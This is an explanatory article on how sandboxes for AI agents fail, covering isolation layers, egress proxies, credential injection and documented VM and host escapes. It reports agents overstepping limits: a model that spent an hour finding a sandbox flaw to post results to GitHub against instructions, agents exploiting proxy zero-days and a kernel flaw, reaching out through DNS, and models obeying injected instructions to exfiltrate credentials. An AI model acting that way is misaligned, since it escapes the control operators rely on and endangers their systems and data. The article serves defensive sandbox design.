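# How sandboxes for AI agents fail: hypervisor flaws, broad network rules, misreading proxies and stored traffic captures

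## What an agent sandbox is and what it is meant to stop

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, reads the result and picks the next one. A sandbox is a closed environment for running software that the operator does not fully trust. Sandboxes for agents that write and run code commonly combine a virtual machine with a proxy. The virtual machine is a computer imitated in software, with its own operating system. The proxy is a program outside the virtual machine that checks the machine's network requests against a policy and forwards those that the policy allows.

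Operators confined untrusted software long before there were agents. Agents are harder to confine because they choose their actions as they go, and the files and web pages they read can influence those choices, as Anthropic notes in *Securely deploying AI agents*. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on confining agent code under Linux, adds that an operator must fix a static policy before the agent has decided what to run. Many users run agents without a sandbox. In *SideKernel* (2026), Prasakis reports an informal survey in which only 26 of 68 coding-agent users were running one, but treats the figure as anecdotal.

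A coding agent asked to upgrade one library in a Python project and get the tests passing again must install packages from a public registry, call the interface of the language model that drives it, and push the result to one repository on GitHub. In *Tracekit Box*, the design of an open-source sandbox, Ghosh (2026) observes that such a job needs a network, credentials and a way to hand back work, and that each of these can also be used to do harm. The agent can send data out over the connection it uses to install packages. If it can read a key, it can send that key anywhere. The work it returns may include files that run automatically on the next push.

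### One command and one web request

When the example agent starts the project's tests, they run as a process in the guest, the virtual machine in which the agent works. The process gets memory and files through the guest kernel, the core of the guest's operating system. The guest has this kernel to itself, whereas a container would share the kernel of the host, the physical machine and its operating system. If a test writes a file, the guest kernel sends the data to a virtual device, software that imitates hardware, in this case a disk. This typically hands control to the hypervisor, which runs guests and keeps them apart from the host and from each other. On Linux, the hypervisor is KVM, a part of the host kernel. It passes the request to the virtual machine monitor, the host program that supplies the guest's devices, such as QEMU or Firecracker. The monitor then has the host kernel write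 the data to the real disk.

An operator should assume that the agent controls everything on its own side of the virtual devices. Docker gives its agents administrator rights inside the guest and relies on the hypervisor boundary to contain them, according to its *Isolation layers* page. A flaw in the guest kernel then does the host little harm. A flaw in the monitor, the hypervisor or the host kernel can allow a VM escape, in which code in the guest can read host memory or run on the host. Firecracker therefore runs microVMs, virtual machines with few virtual devices, which start fast and give an attacker few targets. Anthropic puts Firecracker's start-up time at under 125 milliseconds and its memory overhead at less than 5 MiB.

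A web request leaves by another route. Engineers call traffic out of a sandbox egress, and in a sound design all of it has to pass the proxy. Ghosh takes this literally: the guest has no network card, only a socket to the host. A diagram in Docker's *Architecture* follows one request, such as the example agent's call to its model:

1. The agent prepares the request with a placeholder where the key belongs.
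2. The request leaves the microVM and reaches the proxy on the host.
3. The proxy compares the destination with the policy, which works as an allowlist: a list of permitted destinations, with everything else refused.
4. If the destination passes, the proxy fetches the real key from a credential store on the host.
5. The proxy writes the key into the request's authentication header and forwards the request.
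6. The response returns through the proxy, and the key stays on the host.

Adding the key at the proxy is called credential injection. Docker normally stores the keys in the operating system's keychain. On a Linux server without a keychain, it stores them in a file instead, and it warns in *Manage credentials* that any process able to read that file can retrieve the keys.

Most web traffic is encrypted with TLS, a protocol that also lets the client verify the server's identity from its certificate. A proxy that only forwards TLS traffic can read little more than the destination's name, so it cannot read the request or add a key to it. With TLS termination, the proxy decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again before sending it to the destination. This requires the guest to trust certificates that the proxy issues. Docker uses TLS termination to inject credentials. By default,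 Ghosh's proxy decrypts only connections to hosts for which the operator has registered a key. This leaves less plain text at the proxy, but the operator knows less about what the agent sends to other hosts.

Finally, the proxy can write a log. Docker's policy log lists every request the proxy handled. Collabnix's *Network Control and Proxy-Managed Credentials* recommends checking it to find out why an installation fails. A traffic capture stores the requests and responses themselves, in full or in part. If the proxy captures a request after adding the key, the capture may contain the key. Ghosh's log records the name of each secret and the host that received it, but never the secret's value.

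### Three promises that can fail separately

An operator relies on the sandbox to keep code in the guest, limit traffic to destinations the policy allows, and keep secrets out of the agent's reach. Confining code protects the host. Prasakis points out that restricting traffic both protects the data in the guest from theft and protects outsiders from the agent. Keeping secrets from the agent limits what it can do with other people's services if something turns it against its operator.

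An agent can escape its virtual machine even if the network rules are sound and no key has leaked. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) describes giving OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber the task of escaping a QEMU/KVM guest, which the model did three times. Docker and Ghosh both run the proxy and keep the keys on the same host as the guest, so an intruder who gains full control of that host can also get around the network rules and take the keys. The proxy and credential store would remain protected after such an escape only if they were on a different machine.

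A strong virtual machine does not protect outsiders if the operator leaves the network open, and agents have reached outside systems and people this way without escaping their sandboxes. In an alignment assessment of four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic reports that its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. At the UK's AI Security Institute, agents contacted real people with malicious files and left accounts behind for later agents to reuse. Scientific American reports that these agents never broke out of their sandboxes and that the institute had deliberately switched on internet access to measure the most the models could do.

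Data can leave a sandbox even when its network rules are fully enforced. The allowlist of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had to include Anthropic's API because the product cannot work without it. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a malicious file in a user's folder led Claude to upload other files through that API to an attacker's account. The virtual machine was not breached, and the proxy enforced its rule. This is an indirect path, a route to a forbidden destination through a service that the guest is allowed to use.

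A sandbox can fail to protect secrets simply because it shares a folder with the agent. In one of Docker's modes, the guest receives the developer's repository read-only, so the agent cannot change the files but can still read all of them, including the `.env` files where developers often keep passwords and keys.

### Why an agent tests the boundary

Agents sometimes strain a sandbox by mistake. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that found every shell command hanging and tried to kill every process it had permission to kill. The command timed out. In another run, a model logged in to several of its owner's machines without good reason and tried but failed to get into other employees' machines. If the first model had been running in its own guest, its mistake would have required only a restart. Mistakes strain the code promise mainly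 where the operator has opened the boundary, for example with a shared folder, where deleting a file also deletes it on the host. They strain the traffic promise where the network rules leave neighbouring machines within reach.

An agent may also follow instructions that someone has planted in what it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. For the example agent, the instructions could be in the README file of a package it installs. Attackers usually want data or keys, so the promises about traffic and secrets matter most here. Models have become good at resisting these attacks. On one benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 followed the planted instructions in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5–6% of cases when the attacker could make 100 adaptive attempts. Resistance is much weaker when the instructions seem to come from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher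 at Anthropic persuaded an employee to paste in a prompt that contained a hidden request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped it, by blocking the upload or by keeping the credentials out of reach.

The hardest case is a capable model that keeps pursuing its task. OpenAI told one such model to post its results only to Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on called for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox, found one and made the submission. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. Persistence puts the code promise at more risk than the other two causes do, because a persistent agent may search for zero-days, flaws that an attacker finds or uses before the maintainers have a fix.

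Such an agent also tries the network. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) recounts how agents at OpenAI used zero-days in the only proxy open to them, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September 2026, another OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. Ghosh notes that the network filter did not cover DNS.

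It is hard to tell these causes apart after an incident. In July 2026 Anthropic called the first three of its incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation. After a longer study, the company concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Prasakis avoids the problem by treating the agent as an adversary with full control of the guest, whatever made it hostile, and Ghosh assumes the same. This is sensible when deciding how strong the boundary should be, since a leaked key does the same damage whoever prompted the leak. The cause matters more when deciding what to secure first. For example, an agent that reads many strangers' files needs narrow egress rules and well-protected secrets before it needs a better hypervisor.

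### Docker's five layers

Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in microVMs on a developer's own computer, is a current example of how these parts fit together. Docker divides the protection into five layers and deliberately leaves some openings in each.

| Layer | What it does | What still crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | Gives each sandbox its own kernel and hides the host's processes | Text that the guest writes to the host's clipboard |
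| Network | Sends all TCP traffic, which includes web and SSH connections, through the host's proxy | Connections to destinations on the allowlist |
| Docker Engine | Gives the guest a private service for building and running containers | Nothing directly, but tool servers on the host can use the host's own engine |
| Workspace | Keeps the rest of the host's files out of the guest | The project folder, if the developer shares it, and a store of agent skills |
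| Credentials | Keeps key values on the host | The use of those keys, through the proxy |

The workspace is the largest gap in the sandbox's isolation. By default, `sbx run`, the command that starts a sandbox, shares the current folder with full write access, and the agent's edits appear on the host at once. These edits can include build files, editor tasks and Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs when a developer commits or pushes. Hooks do not appear in the usual list of changes. Code that the agent wrote can therefore run on the host even if the hypervisor has no flaw. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) describes research by the security firm Pillar Security in which the agent stayed inside the sandbox and a trusted program later ran a file it had written. Docker advises developers to review such files as they would a contribution from an untrusted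 contributor.

Docker also offers a clone mode, in which the guest has read-only access to the repository and the agent works on a private copy. Changes reach the host only when the developer fetches them. Ghosh goes further by having the host apply the agent's changes file by file and requiring explicit consent for changes to files that control automation.

Other openings are easier to overlook. If the host runs an SSH agent, a program that holds login keys and signs with them on request, Docker forwards it into the guest by default. The keys stay on the host, but any process in the guest can request a signature, so the example agent could use a key without being able to read it. If the developer registers tool servers locally, they run on the host with the host's permissions. The skills store holds instructions and scripts that several sandboxes can load, so a sandbox with write access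 can change what an agent in another sandbox does. *Default security posture* describes this store as read-only by default, but the text of a diagram on Docker's overview page describes it as writable, so the setting is worth checking.

The network layer blocks every destination without a matching rule, but the default rules include broad patterns such as `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many services besides AI models. The University of Cambridge advises its developers to start with Docker's "Balanced" profile, which permits common development services, and to widen it project by project.

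For the example agent, these choices point to clone mode, with `.env` files moved out of the repository, SSH forwarding and the skills store switched off, and an allowlist that names the package registry, the model provider and GitHub. A rule that permits `github.com` covers every repository there, so the GitHub key's permissions have to limit the agent to one.

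## Choosing the isolation layer

Docker puts each agent in a microVM. Other products use a process sandbox, a container, a user-space kernel or a full virtual machine. These options differ mainly in how much of the host the agent's code can touch. Programs send requests to a kernel through system calls, and Linux has several hundred of them. If the agent's calls go to the host kernel, one reachable flaw in that kernel can let the agent take over the whole machine. If they go to a different kernel, the agent also needs a flaw in whatever separates that kernel from the host.

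### Five ways to confine code

A process sandbox runs the agent as an ordinary program on the host, and the host kernel refuses some of its requests. Linux has Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to restrict system calls, and macOS has Seatbelt. According to Prasakis, the sandboxes built into Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Grok Build rely on the operating system or a language runtime, not a virtual machine. A process sandbox barely slows the agent and lets it use the tools the developer has already installed. It contains the agent only if the host kernel has no exploitable flaw the agent can reach and the policy covers every route out. This protection is enough for a developer who watches the agent work on familiar code and mainly fears a mistaken command. A process sandbox may also be the only convenient choice for native Mac applications, which a Linux guest cannot run.

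A container gives the agent its own view of files, processes and the network, but its system calls still go to the host kernel. It starts quickly and runs at close to full speed, and its software is packaged in an image, so each job begins from the same state. Its isolation depends on the soundness of the host kernel and the container runtime, the program that sets the container up. The operator must also withhold extra privileges and access to Docker's control socket, since either can let the agent take control of the host without exploiting a flaw. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs but leaves open whether the same is true of Seatbelt. A container is enough for the operator's own code on a promptly patched machine that holds nothing else of value.

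gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the agent and the host without using a virtual machine. It is a user-space kernel: an ordinary program that answers the agent's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host kernel. To get out, an agent normally has to defeat gVisor and then find a flaw in the host calls that remain. System calls take longer this way, so work with many small files, such as installing packages, slows down most.

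Some software also needs adjusting. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, ran three agents, their web browsers and Docker inside gVisor on a rented cloud machine. The agents could be root, the administrator account, inside the sandbox without having root rights on the host. But they had to assign fixed network addresses to one group of containers, because gVisor's networking did not work with the usual way of finding them by name. Perot and Chen also had to loosen several settings to run Docker. gVisor gives the models access to a graphics processor by passing requests to the host's Nvidia driver, so isolation also depends on that driver being secure. gVisor suits an operator who runs strangers' code on machines without hardware virtualisation, the processor feature that virtual machines need to run at a reasonable speed.

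A microVM contains an agent only if the hypervisor, the virtual machine monitor, the parts of the host kernel they use and the processor are all secure. Kata Containers runs ordinary containers inside microVMs, so operators can keep their existing images. Amazon runs customers' code in Firecracker microVMs on its Lambda and Fargate services, and Prasakis lists the agent platforms E2B and Vercel Sandbox as other Firecracker users. MicroVMs use some memory for each guest kernel, slow access to shared folders and need hardware virtualisation, which many rented machines do not offer. A microVM is a sensible default for an agent that runs strangers' code unattended, although InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that Firecracker provided only some containment in tests with that model.

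A full virtual machine under QEMU can emulate a whole computer, including graphics, sound and USB devices, and can run Windows or a graphical desktop. It takes longer to start and needs more memory than a microVM. Each extra device also adds code to the monitor that the agent can attack, so emulating more hardware does not make the virtual machine safer. The operator should choose it when the job needs something a microVM lacks, and then remove any devices the job does not use.

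### Why a shared kernel matters more in 2026

Kernel flaws have always threatened containers, but they are now much cheaper to find. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes an automated pipeline that validated 948 local privilege-escalation flaws in Linux in a single run. Such flaws let someone with limited access to a system become root. The pipeline also generated patches for all 948, at a total API cost of $1.2 million.

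Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) describes the stages of the October run, which used an unreleased model. The system examined 2,308 suspected flaws, reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and produced 1,169 working exploits. OpenAI then merged variants of the same flaw, which left 948. The test machines ran a standard Linux distribution with its protections switched on. Each flaw cost $1,279 on average. In July, a run with GPT-5.6 Sol had found 166 flaws for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The cost per flaw fell by more than half in three months, even though kernel developers were fixing flaws during that time.

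Repairs took longer. When the ten days of running and analysis ended, the kernel had fixes for 61 of the flaws, and developers were preparing patches for another 43. A fix protects a sandbox only after the operator has installed it. SecurityWeek reports that on 19 July 2026, agents on OpenAI's own network noticed that the kernel of the machine they ran on had a recently published flaw, CVE-2026-53362. They fetched the public exploit, adapted it to the machine and used it to gain higher privileges. An up-to-date kernel would have stopped this attack.

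A privilege-escalation flaw can defeat a container's isolation, because code that takes control of the shared kernel also controls the host and every other container on it. The figure of 948 is not a count of container escapes. Containers usually block some system calls and privileges that an ordinary user account has, so some of these flaws probably can't be exploited from inside one.

Operators cannot block every system call, because programs need some of them to work. *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* (Whittaker, 2026) describes GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499), a flaw that the firm Nebula Security found with an AI system. The flaw was in futexes, which programs use to coordinate threads, and came from an error in how the kernel cleaned up after a waiting thread. Exploiting it gave an ordinary user root access in about five seconds, with a reported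 success rate of 97%, and the researchers say it also allowed container escapes. Blocking futexes would have broken most software, so the remedy was a kernel update.

In a guest with its own kernel, the same flaws give the agent only root in the guest, which Docker grants its agents from the start. The host kernel still needs prompt patches, because an agent that breaks out through the monitor may land in a restricted process on the host, where a privilege-escalation flaw could let it remove the restrictions.

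### Red Hat's test of three configurations

Perot and Chen saw an agent inside gVisor upload a screenshot to a public image-hosting service without being asked, because it could not display the picture in its chat window. The upload was harmless, but it is an example of data leaving an isolated agent over an open network.

Red Hat, which sells the container platform OpenShift, tested code isolation and egress filtering, separately and together, in July 2026. It set up three pods, a pod being a group of containers that run together, with the same coding agent and the same model in each:

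- **MicroVM only:** the agent ran in a Kata microVM, and nothing filtered its egress.
- **Egress filter only:** the agent ran in an ordinary container under OpenShell, an Nvidia sandbox whose proxy allowed traffic only to the model.
- **Both:** the agent ran under OpenShell inside a Kata microVM.

Red Hat based its data-theft attack on a malicious Git patch. Instructions hidden in the patch would tell the agent to send its environment variables, which often include keys, to an attacker's server. Red Hat ran the data-leaking command directly in each pod, without a model, so the result depends only on the sandbox and not on whether a particular model would have obeyed.

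The other attack used Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a logic flaw in the Linux kernel's cryptographic interface. The flaw let a process change the cached copy of a file it had permission only to read, and affected every unpatched kernel released since 2017. Containers built from the same image on one host can share these cached copies. Red Hat ran the attack in each pod, then started a fresh container from the same image on the same machine. If a harmless marker file had changed in the new container too, the attack had crossed the container boundary.

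Only the pod with both the microVM and the egress filter stopped both attacks. The microVM alone stopped the kernel attack but let the data out. With only the egress filter, the data stayed in, but the kernel attack still changed the marker file in the fresh container, although all of OpenShell's protections were active. The kernel attack failed in the microVM because the guest reaches its files through a mechanism that does not expose the host's cache. Red Hat adds that a change to the guest's own cache would have stayed in the guest.

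Red Hat sells the microVM component and chose one attack to suit each kind of protection. Its test shows that the two protections serve different purposes, but not how often either would stop other attacks. The test did not include an attempt to escape from the microVM.

Where the filter runs also matters. Red Hat warns that an attacker who can alter the kernel's cached files might also alter a security program that runs on the same kernel. In the combined setup, OpenShell runs inside the microVM with the agent, so a flaw in the guest kernel could still threaten the egress filter. A proxy outside the guest, as in Docker's and Ghosh's designs, avoids this weakness.

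### Folders, ports, clipboard and display

Users open parts of the boundary themselves, because a sandbox that shares nothing is awkward to work with. SideKernel, Prasakis's microVM sandbox for Macs, shares the developer's current folder with the guest in both directions as soon as it starts. Prasakis accepts that the agent may read, change or destroy anything in that folder, because developers expect a coding agent to have this access. To use a file elsewhere, the agent must ask from inside the guest, and the user must approve that file on the host. Approving each file would also work for many projects in which the agent needs only a few files.

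SideKernel also forwards network ports automatically, so when a program in the guest starts listening on a port, the developer can open it on the host at once. This is handy for looking at a web application, but Prasakis notes that a malicious agent could use it to expose a harmful service to the host. With Docker Sandboxes, the developer forwards ports by hand, which takes one extra command.

Sharing the clipboard is risky in both directions, though Prasakis lists no risks for it. If the guest can read the host's clipboard at any time, the agent can read a password that the developer has just copied. If the guest can write to it, the developer may paste the agent's text into a host terminal and run a command without reading it properly. An operator who needs the clipboard should let content into the guest only when the user pastes it, and should block the guest from writing to the host's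 clipboard.

An agent that uses a browser or a desktop application also needs a screen. Sharing the host's screen can expose the user's other programs to the agent. Under X11, an older display system that many Linux programs still use, a program connected to the display can usually watch other windows and read what the user types into them. A simulated display inside the sandbox avoids this, and one of the browsers in Perot and Chen's setup includes its own. The user can then follow the agent's work through screenshots.

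### When the host runs the agent's files

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) gives the full results of the Pillar Security research on host programs that trust an agent's files. It reports seven ways around the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity, and almost all the escapes relied on that trust.

| Tool | How the boundary failed | Vendor's response |
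|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A Python extension on the host ran an interpreter that the agent had changed | Fixed |
| Cursor | A Git extension on the host ran a program named in Git settings that the path rules had missed | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The host ran commands from hook settings in the project folder | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Codex CLI | A list of safe commands checked the command's name but not its arguments | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty for a high-severity flaw |
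| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The agent could reach Docker's control socket, and Docker was not subject to the sandbox's rules | Fixed |
| Antigravity | The editor ran a task file that the agent had written | Accepted as valid, but downgraded as hard to exploit |
| Antigravity | A Seatbelt policy that allowed everything not on a list left risky macOS features open | Accepted as valid, but downgraded as hard to exploit |

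Google did not patch the two Antigravity flaws, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Google considered them hard to exploit because a developer would first have to fall for a trick or trust a repository containing planted instructions. That requirement gives some protection to people who open only their own projects, but little to people who use agents to examine unfamiliar code.

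Moving the agent into a microVM would probably have contained the misuse of macOS features and of the supposedly safe command, and it would have kept the agent away from the Docker socket unless the operator shared it. It would not have helped with the Python interpreter, the Git settings, the hooks or the task file if the developer had shared the project folder and opened it in an editor on the host.

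The interpreter flaw is the most relevant to the example agent's job. A Python project often keeps its interpreter and libraries in a folder called a virtual environment, and upgrading a library changes that folder. Developers normally exclude it from Git, so the changes do not appear in code review. The developer should therefore keep the virtual environment and run the tests in the guest. Cohen and colleagues also advise vendors to ask for approval whenever an agent creates or changes files that trigger automation on the host, and to run helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent.

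### Why many users run no sandbox

Isolation doesn't help people who find it too much trouble to use. In Prasakis's survey, 35 of the 68 people who used coding agents had never run them in a sandbox, and seven more had tried one and stopped. Of the 35, 21 had never considered it, 11 knew of no good option and nine thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Seven thought their agent's built-in sandbox was enough, so some of the 35 may have had a process sandbox. But a third of the respondents worked in security, and Prasakis expects sandbox use among developers at large to be well below the survey's 38%.

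Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight had trouble with ports and networking, eight had to set up their tools and logins from scratch, and seven found sharing files hard or slow. Only four said that the sandbox was slow or slowed their machine down. A team that wants its developers to use a microVM should prepare an image with the project's tools already installed, and spend less time cutting milliseconds from the start-up.

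SideKernel tries to address these complaints, sometimes in ways that weaken security, as with its shared folder and automatic ports. Prasakis, who built SideKernel, ran 23 tests of convenience features on it and four other microVM sandboxes for Macs. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, while Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM each passed 12. The tests checked whether a feature existed, not how secure it was, and SideKernel has not had a formal security review.

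### Choosing a layer for the example agent

The example agent runs code from a public registry, and the developer is unlikely to read all of it first. For an unattended run on the developer's own computer, a microVM with a private copy of the repository is therefore the best starting point. Other circumstances can justify a different choice, but every option below also needs an egress filter outside the guest or container.

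| How the job runs | Isolation layer | What to share | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer approves each command, and both the project and the new library are familiar | Process sandbox | The project folder, without keys | A host kernel flaw, or a host program that runs the agent's files |
| The job has a disposable server to itself, with no other work or keys on it | Container, with prompt kernel updates | A copy of the repository | A kernel flaw gives the agent the server |
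| The job runs unattended on a rented machine without hardware virtualisation | gVisor | A copy of the repository | Flaws in gVisor or in the host calls it uses, and software that needs adjusting |
| The job runs unattended on the developer's computer | MicroVM | A private copy, from which the developer fetches reviewed changes | A VM escape, or harmful code that the review misses |
| Many customers' jobs run on one server | A separate microVM for each job | Nothing between jobs | A VM escape exposes other customers |
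| The tests need Windows or a full graphical desktop | Full virtual machine without unneeded devices | A copy of the repository, and a display inside the guest | A larger monitor with more code to attack |

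## Flaws in the hypervisor and the host beneath it

A guest with its own kernel still exchanges memory, disk blocks and network packets with the host, and a mistake in the host code that handles them can let the agent escape. Two of the mistakes researchers disclosed in 2026 had been in Linux for about 16 and 18 years.

### Where a guest's input reaches host code

When the example agent's tests use memory, the host must translate the guest's addresses into its own. Modern processors do most of this in hardware. But if the guest is allowed to run virtual machines itself (nested virtualization), KVM falls back on older code that keeps a separate version of the guest's page tables, which map memory addresses.

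Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) was a flaw in this older code. KVM reuses its tables to save work, but according to The Hacker News (2026), it matched them by address without checking their type. Reusing a table of the wrong type corrupted KVM's records. The host kernel usually detected the damage and halted, which stopped every guest on the machine. In rarer cases, the kernel wrote to memory it had already released. Hyunwoo Kim, who found the flaw, published a demonstration that crashes the host and says he has withheld a second exploit that runs code on the host as root. The fix adds the missing type check.

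To exploit Januscape, an attacker needs root in the guest and a host that offers nested virtualization. Docker's agents already have root, but an operator can block the attack by disabling nested virtualization. Januscape does not affect ARM processors, but choosing them would not have ruled out an escape, because in June Kim had published ITScape, a KVM escape for ARM.

Januscape is also a risk on machines that run no guests. *Januscape and Bad Epoll* (Lukoshko, 2026) warns that Red Hat's Linux and its derivatives let any local user open the device file through which programs use KVM, and that such a user could exploit the flaw to become root. An agent in a process sandbox should therefore have no access to that file. Ubuntu is stricter by default. *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) notes that only root and the members of one group can write to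 the file there.

QEMU, a virtual machine monitor, supplies devices and helper features for many kinds of guest, including some that few people still run. One of these features, VAPIC, exists for old versions of Windows. QEMU did not check where a block of VAPIC's memory could lie, so the block could overlap memory that should have stayed locked. Dinaburg reported the flaw after an agent had used it in an escape. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) reports that Paolo Bonzini, a QEMU maintainer, thinks only Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 need the feature and that the project should retire it. The reader also mentions a patch.

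QEMU can connect a guest to the network through libslirp, a library that processes the guest's packets in an ordinary program on the host. Dinaburg did not know what libslirp was before his test. Debian 12 shipped libslirp 4.7.0, which contained the flaw CVE-2026-9539. Combined with a second bug, this flaw let a guest read and write host memory. The fix was to upgrade the library.

Firecracker and many QEMU installations pass the guest's packets to the host kernel's network code. PwnEscape, a flaw in that code, exposed host memory at the cloud company Vercel in October 2026.

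Guest and host also share a processor. To save time, processors guess what a program will do next, start that work early, and discard the result if the guess was wrong. Traces of the discarded work can remain in the processor's cache, and Spectre attacks measure those traces to infer data the attacker should not be able to read. eSecurity Planet's *Researchers Use Remote Spectre Attack to Leak JWT From Cloudflare Worker* describes how researchers obtained a login token this way. Cloudflare Workers runs many customers' code inside one process, which provides much weaker isolation than a virtual machine, so the case does not show that the same attack would work between guests. Linux includes mitigations for Spectre that slow the system somewhat. Operators can turn them off, but should not do so on a host that runs untrusted code.

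### Trail of Bits' test of GPT 5.6-Cyber

Dinaburg works at the security firm Trail of Bits, which had preview access to GPT 5.6-Cyber. He wanted to know whether the model could escape the kind of virtual machine he would normally use as a sandbox, and set the task as a capture-the-flag contest, won by reading a hidden file. The guest ran under QEMU/KVM on his development machine, which had Debian 12 and an AMD Zen 3 processor. The agent ran on the host and logged in to the guest over SSH. It could do anything inside the guest, and it could download source code and research papers. After each round, Dinaburg updated more of the host.

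| Round | Software on the host | Flaws the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debian 12, not fully updated | Januscape | The host froze |
| 2 | Debian 12 with its newest kernel, and Debian's libslirp | CVE-2026-9539 and a libslirp bug without a CVE | Escape |
| 3 | Debian's kernel, with a minimal QEMU and libslirp built from the latest source | Three zero-days, and a kernel flaw that Debian had not fixed | Escape |

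The first round lasted about an hour. The host froze, and Dinaburg could find out why only because a session he had left open still showed the agent's output. The agent had recognised that the kernel was vulnerable to Januscape, written an exploit and tried it.

By the second round, Dinaburg had installed the newest kernel available in Debian 12, but Debian's libslirp package was still vulnerable. The library's developers had fixed the second bug without requesting a CVE, the public identifier that distributions and scanning tools use to track security flaws. Someone who checked the machine against a list of CVEs would have found at most one of the two problems.

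In the third round, the agent worked for stretches of about 12 hours. It found a print server on the host with a known flaw, but AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits what each program may do, kept it from completing the attack. It also tried to read host memory through processor flaws, but the results were unreliable. Then it searched the source code of the kernel, QEMU and their libraries until it had found enough flaws for an escape. CyberInsider lists one in QEMU, two in KVM and one in libslirp, and says the agent found others it did not need. Kernel developers had already fixed one of the KVM flaws, but Debian's kernel lacked the fix because nobody had recognised the bug as a security problem.

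Escapes of this kind have been rare and expensive. Google's reward programme for KVM flaws pays up to $250,000 for a full escape. Dinaburg's own part was mainly restarting the machine when it froze.

### How much the test proves

Dinaburg counts three escapes, but the agent completed only two. In the first round its exploit crashed the host, which Kim's public demonstration could already do. Dinaburg writes that no public exploit existed, but this is true only of a complete exploit. He has no doubt that the agent would have succeeded with more work, which is plausible given the later rounds, though the first round does not show it.

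The agent was also told to escape, so the test measures what the model can do, not how often an agent with an ordinary job would try. This is only slightly reassuring for operators, because the OpenAI model that was trying to submit its results on GitHub looked for a flaw in its sandbox without being told to.

Starting the agent on the host probably made the job easier. An agent there can look up the kernel version and installed packages, which an agent inside the guest would have to infer. It also keeps running when an experiment crashes the guest. Dinaburg's times are therefore a poor guide to how long an agent inside the guest would need. He chose this arrangement because he expected such crashes, and he judged that he could check any final exploit for cheating.

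The processor mitigations were off, but this matters little because the agent tried to escape through the processor, gave up, and eventually escaped through software flaws. It got more important help from the person who restarted the host after every crash. In a company's data centre, repeated crashes of one host should lead an engineer to inspect the guest that was running on it, so the agent might get only one or two attempts.

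Even the third round used Debian's kernel rather than the latest upstream one. The upstream kernel would have blocked one step of the chain, although the agent might have found a substitute. The test also covered only one model on one machine and does not provide a success rate.

These reservations affect the speed and the odds of success more than the main result. With internet access and several long runs, a model found and combined previously unreported flaws in a widely used virtual machine monitor. An operator who gives such a model a general-purpose virtual machine should plan for a possible escape.

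### What Firecracker avoids

One objection to the test is that QEMU was the wrong monitor to use. The final escape used VAPIC and libslirp, and Firecracker has neither. Firecracker also has few devices, so an agent would have less code to search for replacements.

Dinaburg also tried the agent against Firecracker. It froze the machine through further flaws in the Linux kernel, all of which already had upstream fixes, but it did not escape. He considers Firecracker a substantially harder target but thinks the agent might have succeeded with more time. The result supports the case for microVMs, though one failed attempt cannot show how much safer they are.

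The crash came from the host kernel, which a smaller monitor does not replace. If Firecracker avoids a networking library by passing packets to the kernel, flaws in the kernel's network code matter more.

A count of past flaws is also not enough to choose a product, because one with few CVEs may be sound or may have had little scrutiny. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compare five sandbox products on exposure to the host, information leaks, public CVE history, speed of patching, testing with malformed input, and how well they combine with other defences. They conclude that no single measure is enough for a comparison. Operators who use a hosted sandbox cannot install kernel fixes themselves, so they should ask the vendor how soon a fix reaches the machines.

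### PwnEscape and Vercel's hosts

Vercel Sandbox runs each customer's code in a separate Firecracker microVM. While taking part in Vercel's bounty programme, Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found that a guest could still obtain memory from the host. He used GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reasoning while people directed the work and checked its findings.

AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026), a notice from the makers of a Linux distribution, explains the cause. Network packets carry a checksum, a number that reveals transmission errors. A guest can leave the calculation to the host and tell it where in the packet the result belongs. The host kernel did not compare that position with the packet's header. If the guest gave a wrong position, the kernel overwrote a header it had already checked and then used the wrong header length. The code responsible dates from 2008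 and 2010.

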